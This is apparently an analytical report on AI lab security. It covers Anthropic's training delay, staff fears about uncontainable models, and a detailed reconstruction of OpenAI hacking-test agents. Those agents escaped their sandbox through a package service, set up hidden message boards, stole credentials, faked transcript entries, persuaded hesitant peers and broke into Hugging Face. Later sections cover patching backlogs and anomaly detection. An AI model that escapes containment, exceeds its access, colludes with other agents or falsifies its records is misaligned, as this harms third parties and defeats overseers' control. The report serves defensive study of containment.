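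On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, although no incident had prompted the delay. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Amodei said the delay's main purposes were to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its aims match its developers' intentions (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He said Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

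He called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The commercial cost is substantial, but the delay adds only modestly to safety unless staff use the time well. If attack ability doubled every six months, as in the earlier illustration, the delay alone would help about as much as making defences 17% harder to beat. It also does nothing about the models the company already has.

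Another of Anthropic's measures applies more directly to internal use. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The delay, which Anthropic calls experimental, gives staff time to study the model first.

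Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI think measures on this scale fall well short. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that unreleased models, far more powerful than the public ones, had proved difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that these models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. One researcher made the ceiling argument, expecting models smarter than people to "be able to trick us successfully".

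The sources are anonymous and outsiders cannot check the tests, so the report is better evidence of what staff believe than of how close the models are to any ceiling. But the staff can see models that METR's spring assessment could not have covered.

Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would stop customers from misusing them, but it would not reduce the risk of rogue internal deployment, and could increase it if the lab gave the models more of its own work. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills.

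Neither company has accepted that there is a level of capability it must not exceed. Amodei considers a general halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. To stop in time, a company needs to know roughly how capable its models are. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR post from November, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Earlier that month, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning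 threshold.

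## What the July 2026 OpenAI incident shows about which defences held

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test left their isolated environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face. As far as is publicly known, they did not copy their own weights or try to. The incident is still the best available evidence on how real defences stand up to capable agents. The agents got past a sandbox, network rules and logins, and a model trying to reach its weights would face the same kinds of obstacles.

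### What the agents were after

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can break into a program by using one particular flaw. An agent proves that it succeeded by retrieving hidden data called a flag. OpenAI gave the test to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and to a research model that it had trained for persistence and did not intend to release. Agents running on the research model did most of the damage.

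OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which should have worked alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a review by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 of the agents discovered a way to leave each other messages in an internal service that supplied software packages. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face.

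Tasks that the agents could not solve drove much of this. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and some of those are probably impossible. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents wanted the test's solutions. METR's account differs. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained by cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed by handing in the flags.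 Their own weights would not have helped them find the solutions or learn how the scorer worked.

OpenAI attributes the habit partly to training. When their tools did not work, agents sometimes probed their surroundings for another way to finish the task, and were rewarded when they found one. This probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

### From the first escape to containment

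| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the package service. Around this time an OpenAI team notices forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. |
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator rights over the package service. |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
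| July 4 to 6 | The agents' traffic crashes the package service. Staff find the break-in, block the flaw behind it, remove the shared credential from new workloads and rebuild the service. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and set up new message boards. |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was behind it. |
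| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests. |
| July 20 to 21 | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack, informs the company and makes its role public. |

The alert that led OpenAI to contain the agents came 54 days after they first accessed the internet. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the company did not know about the Hugging Face break-in until a week after it happened. On July 17, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the unknown attacker had affected its data.

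### What OpenAI has disclosed about the weights

OpenAI's technical report mentions weights only when describing the clean-up, during which the company locked down the research model and related models. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), which summarises the findings, lists tighter control of access to weights among the improvements, which OpenAI attributes to both the incident and the abilities of the upcoming Astra model. Neither document states whether the agents reached any weights or obtained a credential that would have given access to them.

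That gap matters because on July 19 agents gained administrator control of a research cluster (a group of servers that staff manage together) and read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from a central store. These included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The cluster supported the virtual machines (simulated computers) in which agents run their commands, so the weights were probably elsewhere. But one of the 956 secrets could easily give access to another part of the company.

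In September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still described the intrusion as the most severe activity of its kind that the company had found from its models. This is slightly reassuring, because theft of weights would arguably be worse. However, that page is about harm to outsiders, so OpenAI might not have discussed a purely internal problem there.

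### Six kinds of failure

The agents exploited several kinds of failure, most of which have well-known remedies. The table gives a judgement of how much each type of remedy would have helped.

| Failure | General gain | Lab-specific control | Management decision | Memory-safe code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-days in a third-party package service | Partial: the supplier could have found them first | Strong: keep agents off shared services | Partial: order a search for flaws before letting agents use the service | No help |
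| One credential shared by many workloads | Partial: least privilege is standard, but each company has to apply it | Strong: give each agent its own identity | Strong: OpenAI shared it by choice | No help |
| User credentials exposed online | Strong: platforms can search for exposed credentials and cancel them | Partial: agents without internet access cannot use them | No help | No help |
| Publicly known kernel flaw left unpatched | Strong: patch faster | Partial: add another layer of isolation | Partial: set a deadline for patches | Possible help |
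| Indirect network paths | Partial: segmentation is a standard method | Strong: close every route through supporting services | Strong: OpenAI accepted the route because it was useful | No help |
| Alerts not acted on | Little: the alarms went off | Partial: shut tests down automatically | Strong: stop the test until somebody has explained the alert | No help |

OpenAI had to make most of the fixes, because they depended on what it let its agents reach and when it chose to stop them. The exposed credentials and the kernel flaw were the only problems that general progress in cybersecurity could largely have solved without a decision specifically about agents.

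### Flaws in the package service

The agents found at least four previously unknown flaws in the package service. OpenAI describes them as errors in checking permissions, forwarding requests and trusting outside data, so memory-safe code would not have removed any of them.

At Hugging Face, the agents used one flaw of the kind that memory-safe code prevents, and it leaked a small piece of a server's memory. But they had got production credentials through a different flaw about ten hours earlier, so fixing the memory flaw would probably have changed little.

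OpenAI's repairs of July 5 and 6 give a rough measure of how long a fix can delay another break-in. Just after the rebuild, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the package service failed. OpenAI resumed its tests on July 7, and by 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents were on the internet again. Their attempts to regain administrator rights failed on July 9 and did not succeed until July 13, when they used another zero-day. Blocking the known flaw therefore gave OpenAI about six days of testing without an administrator-level break-in, but less than two days without unauthorised internet access.

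This is a slightly unfair test of patching, because OpenAI describes blocking the routes it knew about but doesn't describe a thorough search for others before it restarted. The agents had shown in June that they could find flaws in this service, so its makers or OpenAI could have used a similar model to look for more. Still, restarting while the agents could reach the same service risked their finding a second flaw of the same sort.

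The rebuild also erased the message board, but it could not remove what the research model had learned. OpenAI had trained the model during weeks when agents were using such a board and reaching the internet through the package service. When the tests resumed, the model's agents soon rebuilt both the board and the route to the internet. After an ordinary break-in, a company can wipe the compromised server and start afresh, but here OpenAI returned the wiped server to a model it had inadvertently trained to misuse that server.

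### Credentials and a known flaw

OpenAI had shared the package-service credential so that agents could install software. The agents built their original message board using only that credential, without exploiting any flaw. This is the incident's clearest example of an insider problem, because the agents misused access that the company had given them.

Giving each agent its own identity might not have prevented the board, because after OpenAI withdrew the shared credential in July, the agents found a way to leave messages without it.

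Stolen credentials can also remain usable after the agent that stole them is gone. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on July 19, agents running on another internal model, a relative of Astra, found signing keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to create a new administrator credential. The later agents did not have to repeat the original break-in, so stopping the earlier agents would not have been enough unless OpenAI also found and replaced the credentials they had taken.

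The exposed user credentials were outside OpenAI's control. On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. Phishing-resistant logins would not have helped, because nobody had to trick the owners into revealing anything. Hugging Face or the owners could have cancelled the credentials if they had noticed them first, which would also have stopped human thieves from using them.

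The kernel flaw is the simplest argument for faster patching. On July 19, agents noticed that the machine hosting their environment ran a Linux kernel with a publicly known flaw, and they adapted a published attack to take over the machine. OpenAI calls the flaw "recent" but does not give the date of the patch, so the machine may have been days or months behind. OpenAI also does not explain what kind of error was involved, though it may have been a memory error, since most of the kernel is written in C.

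Patching the kernel flaw promptly still would not have protected the stored secrets. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents began reading the 956 secrets more than an hour before they used the flaw.

### Indirect routes to the internet

The block on direct internet access worked. On July 9, an agent took over the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls stopped the connection. The agent got out through the package service, which had its own internet access for fetching software.

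OpenAI had built the environment this way because many research tasks need new packages, and an internal service seemed safer than letting agents contact public websites directly. That reasoning would have been sound if the package service had been harder to break into than the network controls.

The same service was supposed to give agents packages without letting them communicate, and it held keys that the agents later stole. Its failure therefore weakened several protections at once, like the single administrator account in the earlier illustration.

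The agents did not need to send much data out to cause this damage, because keys and commands are tiny. The largest transfer whose size OpenAI gives is a 731-megabyte file, which the agents brought in from outside. The two-terabyte weights file in the earlier example is about 2,700 times as large. The incident is therefore not evidence against egress limits, since a limit that allowed this attack could still greatly slow a copy of the weights.

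### Alerts that did not stop the tests

OpenAI's ordinary alarms went off three times. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected scanning on the research network. Such alerts are hard to interpret during a hacking test, because the agents are expected to behave like hackers, but the responders interpreted this one fairly well. They worked out that agents were using the package service both to exchange messages and to get into the rest of the network. On-call staff then advised that the run did not have to stop.

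Staff learned how far the agents had got only after the agents crashed the service, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), which reports on a presentation at the Black Hat security conference. Even then, the leaders in charge of the response did not understand the importance of the message board. Another team had seen an agent use it in late May, and the June responders had found it too. The people who decided to resume the tests did not have the information they needed, although others at OpenAI did.

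Stopping the run on June 27 would have ended the agents' administrator access eight days earlier. But it would have prevented the Hugging Face attack only if OpenAI had also changed what its agents could reach, because the early July repairs did not keep the agents off the internet for long.

On Sunday, July 19, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. That would be a respectable weekend response to a human intruder, but most of the damage to OpenAI's own cluster happened during that time. The agents began reading the stored secrets at 14:43, took over the underlying machine at 15:59 and created a new administrator account at 16:48.

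OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting dangerous behaviour. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On July 19, this procedure would have stopped the tests by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents started on the secrets.

### Defences that held at other companies

Some outside defences did better. The agents took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base for attacking Hugging Face. But they did not get from that customer's space into Modal's platform or other customers' data. Cloud companies have to keep customers apart for ordinary commercial reasons, and here that separation also limited how far the AI agents got.

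Hugging Face detected the attack itself and shut the agents out. According to The Decoder, its investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents had carried out in roughly two and a half days, or about five a minute. The Record reports that when the security team tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the attempts, so the team used an openly published model on the company's own computers instead.

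Hugging Face was only partly responsible for ending the attack, though. Redwood Research found that many of the most active agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, a day before Hugging Face locked out the rest. The reviewers think an outside process ended those runs, but they don't know which one.

Narrow permissions also helped in some cases. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent took over a Hugging Face server and obtained its temporary credentials, but these gave it little access beyond that server. Other agents found broader credentials and went from a single server process to administrator access over several clusters in less than 13 hours. Nobody merged the code change that agents proposed to one of Hugging Face's private projects, and the company found no evidence that agents had tampered with the public models it hosts.

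The attack is a warning about the fourth barrier, a copied model's need for a place to run. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers without permission. But those servers processed datasets, and OpenAI does not say whether any had chips that could run a large model.

The models' own scruples were a weak defence. Some agents read the message board, concluded that the others were hacking real systems and declined to join. A few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But one agent that had hesitated to attack Hugging Face did so after another posted a message telling it to go.

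### What OpenAI changed

Most of OpenAI's repairs are standard practice that any company with valuable data might adopt. It is restricting outgoing connections to approved destinations, running untrusted code in virtual machines and adding a second, independent layer of network isolation. It is also putting more sensors on individual machines and planting tripwires, which are decoys that alert staff when somebody touches them. OpenAI also took the more drastic step of removing the package service from this research environment.

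OpenAI is also building tools that use its models to attack its research systems regularly, so that staff can find new gaps before an agent does. Companies have long hired people to attack their systems, but rarely as often as a model could.

Other repairs concern the models themselves and have no exact equivalent in ordinary computer security. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working, whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. It is also training agents to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority over them.

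OpenAI had such monitors before the incident but did not run them on these tests. It calculates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI had improved that version using what it learned from the incident, so it may do less well against an attack OpenAI has not yet studied.

In another experiment, OpenAI gave its models the instructions and supporting software that it uses for ChatGPT customers. This reduced their tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. If the number of attackers had fallen in the same proportion, about seven agents would have taken part instead of 700. But a single agent found both the 14 Hugging Face credentials and the first way to extract secrets from the company's servers, so a few agents might have been enough to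 start the attack.

OpenAI calls for overlapping controls and concludes that least privilege, isolation and strong logins "remain as vital as ever". The incident supports both points. The direct internet block, the repair of the known flaw and the alarms all worked roughly as intended, but each failed to contain the agents because too few other controls backed it up.

OpenAI described several of the repairs as unfinished in August. The outside reviewers did not assess them.

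### How far the evidence can be trusted

OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to test what they could do, and had told them to hack. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often an ordinary agent would attack anyone. It is better evidence about sandboxes and network controls, because OpenAI had left those on and expected them to hold. The purpose of the test does not explain why OpenAI didn't monitor the agents' reasoning, since monitoring would not have reduced the abilities it wanted to measure.

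Almost everything known about the failures inside OpenAI comes from the company itself, which worked with outside advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike. Hugging Face's investigation provides separate evidence, but only about its own systems. METR and Redwood Research also carried out a review, but OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and was allowed to remove non-public information from what they wrote. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before it was published or check its claims, and their agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and the extent of the break-in from the review.

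METR took no payment for the work. It acknowledges that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. Regulators may not be able to make up for this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, notes that Europe's rules may not cover the internal model that OpenAI considers mainly responsible.

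The reviewers had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long. They could not read all of these, so they relied heavily on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Those agents made mistakes that the reviewers took some time to catch. The reviewers noticed no deliberate deception but were not confident they would have spotted it.

The agents had also tampered with some of the records. Redwood Research estimates that about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, which all appear to be small experiments. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, so the two accounts either conflict or refer to different records. Because the reviewers could not rule out subtler fakes, the transcripts are more reliable for showing what the agents did than for ruling out other actions.

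## Whether patching can keep pace with models that find flaws

Faster patching would have closed the known kernel flaw that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026, but not the zero-days in the company's package service. AI models now find such unknown flaws far faster than people used to. Defenders can use the same models, so much depends on how quickly people can fix the flaws they find.

### From discovery to installation

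A flaw goes through five steps before a computer is safe from it:

1. A person or an AI model discovers the flaw.
2. The finder reports it, usually in private, to the software's maintainers, the people responsible for its code.
3. The maintainers check the report and write a fix.
4. They release the fix, often with a public notice and an entry in CVE, the international catalogue of known flaws.
5. Everyone who runs the software installs the new version.

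Flaws can take decades to find. Anthropic's *Claude Security* mentions some in widely used open-source software that expert reviewers had missed for that long before the company's models found them. Reporting can also be slow, because a person must first reproduce a model's finding to confirm it. Anthropic (2026) calls this human review "the rate limiting step" in its own programme, and has confirmed some flaws that it has not yet had the capacity to report.

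Installing a patch is often the slowest step. The Center for AI Safety lists some reasons: security staff have forgotten a system exists, its manufacturer has gone out of business, regulations make changes difficult (as with medical devices), or the update needs testing alongside other software. Even when attackers are already using a flaw, the median time to patch it is 87 days, according to a Moody's study covered in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026).

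A released fix also endangers anyone who is slow to install it. An attacker can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, which is still present on every computer running the old version. Google's threat researchers told Greig (2026), in *Google*, that attackers are getting better at using AI for this. The researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, and attributed the rise to quick attacks on high-risk flaws rather than to a large increase in new zero-days.

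Estimates of how long defenders have to install a fix differ widely. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), from VulnCheck, a company that sells data on flaws, puts the median time from publication to known exploitation at 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025. VulnCheck includes old flaws that attackers have only recently started exploiting, which raises its median and probably explains part of the gap. On either estimate, taking 87 days to patch is too slow for a large share of flaws. The US agency CISA now recommends patching the most dangerous ones in as little as three days.

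Installing patches faster doesn't help the first victims of a zero-day. Garrity found evidence that attackers had exploited 23% of the flaws newly added to VulnCheck's list on or before the day those flaws were published. That probably understates the problem, since nobody can list a flaw that an attacker is using unnoticed. An agent that finds its own way out of a sandbox would also be using a flaw that nobody had reported or fixed.

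Finding more flaws also makes existing patching delays more dangerous. The number of published flaws left unpatched on a system is roughly the number published each month multiplied by the average patching delay in months. If a company's software receives 100 fixes a month and the company installs each one after 30 days, it has about 100 known flaws unpatched at any time. At 1,000 fixes a month, it has about 1,000, and would have to install fixes within three days to get back to 100. The flaws were already in the software, but attackers can now learn about them from the fixes.

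### What the 2026 figures measure

By mid-November 2026, the year's newly catalogued flaws had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for all of 2025, according to VulnCheck figures in Loupia (2026), *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*. VulnCheck says researchers found most of them with the help of AI. The count does not show how many flaws remain, and it gives trivial and disastrous flaws equal weight.

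Google's monthly count of disclosed flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Better searching probably explains most of the increase, since software is very unlikely to have become twice as flawed in seven months, although AI-written code may have added some new flaws.

Attackers use only a small share of published flaws. Garrity put it at 1.4% for the first half of 2026, dividing the 495 flaws that VulnCheck newly identified as exploited by the number published in the same period. Many of the 495 were published earlier, so 1.4% is not the share of this year's flaws that attackers have used. Some of this year's flaws will also join the list later, because evidence of exploitation can take months or years to appear.

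The share of published flaws that are exploited was 2.7% in late 2023. It has fallen because publication grew faster than exploitation. In the first half of 2026, published flaws rose by 45% from the previous six months, while newly exploited flaws rose by 10%. The share also depends on whose list of exploited flaws is used. CISA's list gives a share of about 0.2%. By November 10, CISA had added just over 200 flaws to it, and the year's total of published flaws stood at about 95,000, according to Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*.

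The low share of flaws that are exploited helps an ordinary company, because its staff can patch those flaws first. It is less reassuring for a lab worried about its own models. Criminals tend to choose flaws that work against many victims, but a model trying to leave one particular lab might need only one flaw, and could use one that no criminal has used.

Microsoft's figures concern a later stage, the release of fixes. Krebs (2026) reports in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* that the company fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in all of 2020, its previous record year. By November 10 its total for the year had passed 5,100. A year earlier, it was fixing about 100 a month. The totals do not show how many reported flaws Microsoft has yet to fix, or how many customers have installed the fixes.

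### The queue at Anthropic's programme

Anthropic publishes figures for several stages of finding and fixing flaws. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, which gives partners access to its model Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source software, and keeps a public ledger of the flaws it reports. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Garrity found 217 flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger in early November, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers.

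The figure of 217 undercounts repairs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared it with Anthropic's dashboard, which gives 629 patched flaws because it includes every reported flaw that maintainers have since fixed, whether or not they replied to the report. Cornelißen also points out that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and patch flaws in their own products without the ledger recording them. Neither count shows whether anyone has installed the patches.

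The dashboard gives these totals for November 2, 2026:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported. In May the share was only 6%, or 97 of 1,596, according to a dashboard passage quoted in Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Although the share doubled, the number of unpatched flaws tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,450, because in that time Anthropic reported roughly 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched roughly three.

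Some of the reports in that queue are false alarms. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without an outside check, and warns that these may include false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) covers 34 of those. He had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor, and not yet decided on the other nine. If the unchecked reports to other projects were wrong as often, at least 1,800 of them would need no security fix. curl may be an unusual case, but maintainers have to read false reports before rejecting them, which leaves less time for real repairs.

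Checking flaws carefully before reporting them seems to help. Cornelißen's own group, which also searches open-source projects with AI, reproduces each flaw and includes the evidence in its report. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. This programme is much smaller and the group is reporting its own results, so the comparison is only weak evidence that maintainers can work quickly when they get a manageable number of solid reports.

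### How far AI speeds up repair

In 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for automated systems that find and patch flaws. The seven teams' systems found 54 flaws in four hours of computing, according to Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*. That number counts discoveries and doesn't measure the quality of the repairs. It is also old for this field. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, according to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Firefox's developers rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth as many such flaws as they fixed in all of 2025.

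Some products now both find and patch flaws. Anthropic's Claude Security drafts a patch for each confirmed flaw, and a person has to approve the change before it is used. Microsoft, which credits AI with helping to find and fix its flaws, went from about 100 fixes a month to more than 1,000 within a year. That increase is the best evidence that repair can speed up on a large scale. But Microsoft controls its own code and can pay engineers to review patches, whereas many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers.

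Even a model that wrote perfect patches would leave the slowest work, testing and installing them, still to be done. Suppose a fix takes ten days to write and 60 days to test and install. If a model writes it in an hour, the whole process still takes about 60 days instead of 70, or about 14% less time. In *Microsoft Plugs Nearly 1,000 Security Holes* (2026), Krebs reports security experts' warning that many organisations already struggle with the more labour-intensive job of testing and deploying so many fixes.

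AI could automate some of that testing too. Schneier on Security's essay describes, as speculation, a future in which developers find and repair flaws before releasing their software, and another in which companies patch running software without waiting for its maker. The second raises questions about who checks the patch and who is liable if it breaks something. Automatic patching would also be a problem for a lab, because a model allowed to install its own changes on the lab's servers has much of the access that the lab is trying to restrict.

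### A finite stock or a lasting backlog

People who expect defenders to win argue that a program contains a limited number of flaws. Each repair removes one for good, so if maintainers keep searching with strong models and add few new flaws, they will eventually have little left to find. Buterin's expectation that the "endgame" favours defence depends on a similar argument.

One can estimate how many flaws remain by checking how often separate searches find the same ones. If two independent searches find *a* and *b* flaws, with *m* in common, the total is roughly *a* × *b* / *m*. If each search finds 100 flaws, the estimated total is 200 when they share 50 and 2,000 when they share only five. The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice, similar models will tend to find the same easy flaws, so the estimate can be too low.

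Other people already find some of the same flaws as Anthropic. VulnCheck describes a case in which another company, AISLE, had found a flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic's ledger also lists more than 1,600 duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, and says the company withdraws findings that repeat a known issue. VulnCheck therefore seems to misread the duplicates when it treats them as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first. The duplicates show that Anthropic's searches keep finding some of the same flaws, but they are weak evidence of how many flaws everyone else would find.

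The opposite forecast is that, for a long time, models will find flaws faster than they can be patched. In October 2026, experts told Todd that repair was the real bottleneck (*Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). Anthropic had said much the same in May. According to an article reposted on longform.social, it gave three reasons for the small number of patches by then: its 90-day disclosure window was still open for many flaws, some maintainers had patched flaws without announcing it, and the people who do this work were already overloaded.

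The first of those reasons should matter less with time, but the overload may persist. Companies keep writing code, increasingly with AI, and each stronger model may find flaws that earlier ones missed. Firefox shows no sign of running out of flaws. People have searched it for decades and Claude searched it again in early 2026, yet a single release in November still fixed almost 100.

Both forecasts could come true, each for different software. A browser maker with a large security team and automatic updates might eventually fix most of the flaws that current models can find. Nobody will do that for an abandoned program or an old network device whose maker no longer exists. Even if defenders eventually win, a lab has to contain its models in the years before then, when the models can already find zero-days and the repairs are incomplete.

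Attackers have exploited fewer AI-discovered flaws than the discovery figures might suggest. Garrity found that they had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws whose discovery researchers credited to AI, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general.

In the first half of 2026, attackers targeted about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, which Garrity describes as level with 2024 and 2025. So early attacks have not increased along with discoveries. But the data mostly cover the period before the strongest models were widely available, and Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first attacker that Google believes used AI to develop a zero-day exploit.

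### Which fixes reach a lab

A lab benefits most from other people's patches when they fix widely used software. Anthropic's list of published flaws includes some in the Linux kernel and in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. It also includes flaws in runc and Firecracker, which companies use to isolate workloads from each other. A lab may build its sandboxes from components like these, so a fix that a volunteer writes for a web host can also make it harder for an agent to escape its sandbox.

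The lab still has to install the fix, and it has reason to delay because restarting a server can interrupt a training run or take a model offline. An agent inside the network may be able to see which versions the lab's machines run, as OpenAI's agents did when they noticed the unpatched kernel. The time between a fix's release and its installation is therefore more dangerous for a lab than it would be if all its attackers were outside the network.

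Specialised AI software has fewer users, so fewer people look for its flaws, though attackers have started to. Garrity counted 28 flaws known to have been exploited in AI products, including tools for building models, spreading work across many machines and running agents. VulnCheck saw attackers exploit ten of them on machines it had set up to observe attacks. The driver for a recent AI chip has likewise had little time for outside testing. A lab that is among the first to use the chip may have to find the driver's flaws itself and then wait for the manufacturer to repair them.

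A lab has to find and fix the flaws in tools it writes for itself, such as the program that passes an agent's commands to a sandbox. Outsiders cannot read the code, so they will not report or repair its flaws. The lab is also responsible for settings, such as which agents may open the weights file.

### Testing a new model on the lab's own systems

A developer has a large advantage over other defenders because it has each new model before anyone else. It can have the model search a copy of the developer's systems for flaws, fix what the model finds, and only then give the model wide access. The Center for AI Safety recommends a similar order for the public release of models that are better at finding flaws. It says developers should first run these models privately on widely used software, then wait until the fixes are widely deployed before releasing them.

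A lab should be judged safer only once it has repaired the flaws a model finds, so it matters whether repairs come before wide access. Suppose a new model can find 40 usable flaws in a lab's systems and the staff can repair four a week, so that repairing them all takes ten weeks. If the lab gives the model wide access after two weeks, 32 flaws are still open, and the lab knows that this model can find them. Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait, which applies to using new models for research on future ones, would probably be too short for repairs on that scale.

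Instead of waiting for a patch to every flaw, a lab can disconnect the affected service, as OpenAI eventually did with its package service, or keep agents away from it until the supplier releases a fix. These are often the only quick options for outside software, because many of the flaws Anthropic has reported still have no patch.

The search could also miss flaws, or the model could withhold some if its aims are bad. Older models and human testers can search the same systems, which would reveal some omissions, but not flaws that only the new model can find. The lab has to repeat the search with each generation, because a new model may find flaws that even a thorough search by its predecessor missed.

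## Whether anomaly detection can spot a model misusing access it was given

Anomaly detection is the general security measure most likely to catch an agent misusing permissions it already has, because it examines what an account does after logging in. Patching does not stop this kind of misuse. Whether anomaly detection works depends on how unusual the misuse looks compared with the lab's agents' other activity, and on how staff respond to alerts.

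### From records to an alert

Anomaly detection usually has four steps:

1. The system collects records of events, such as logins, file reads and network connections, along with the person, machine or program responsible for each.
2. From past records, it builds a baseline for each of them, which is a statistical description of their normal behaviour.
3. It scores new events by how far they depart from the baseline.
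4. When a score passes a set threshold, it alerts a person.

The simplest anomaly score is the number of standard deviations between a measurement and its average. The standard deviation measures how much a quantity normally varies. Suppose an agent reads 5 gigabytes on an average day, with a standard deviation of 2. A day with 9 gigabytes is two standard deviations above average. If the amounts follow a bell curve, a day at least that high happens by chance about once every six weeks, so it is very weak evidence of misuse.

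Other scores are based on the pattern of activity. The system in *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (2026) gives a language model ten recent events from a user's record and the most similar periods from that user's past. The model checks for new destinations, unusual timing and changes in the order of actions, then returns 17 risk scores.

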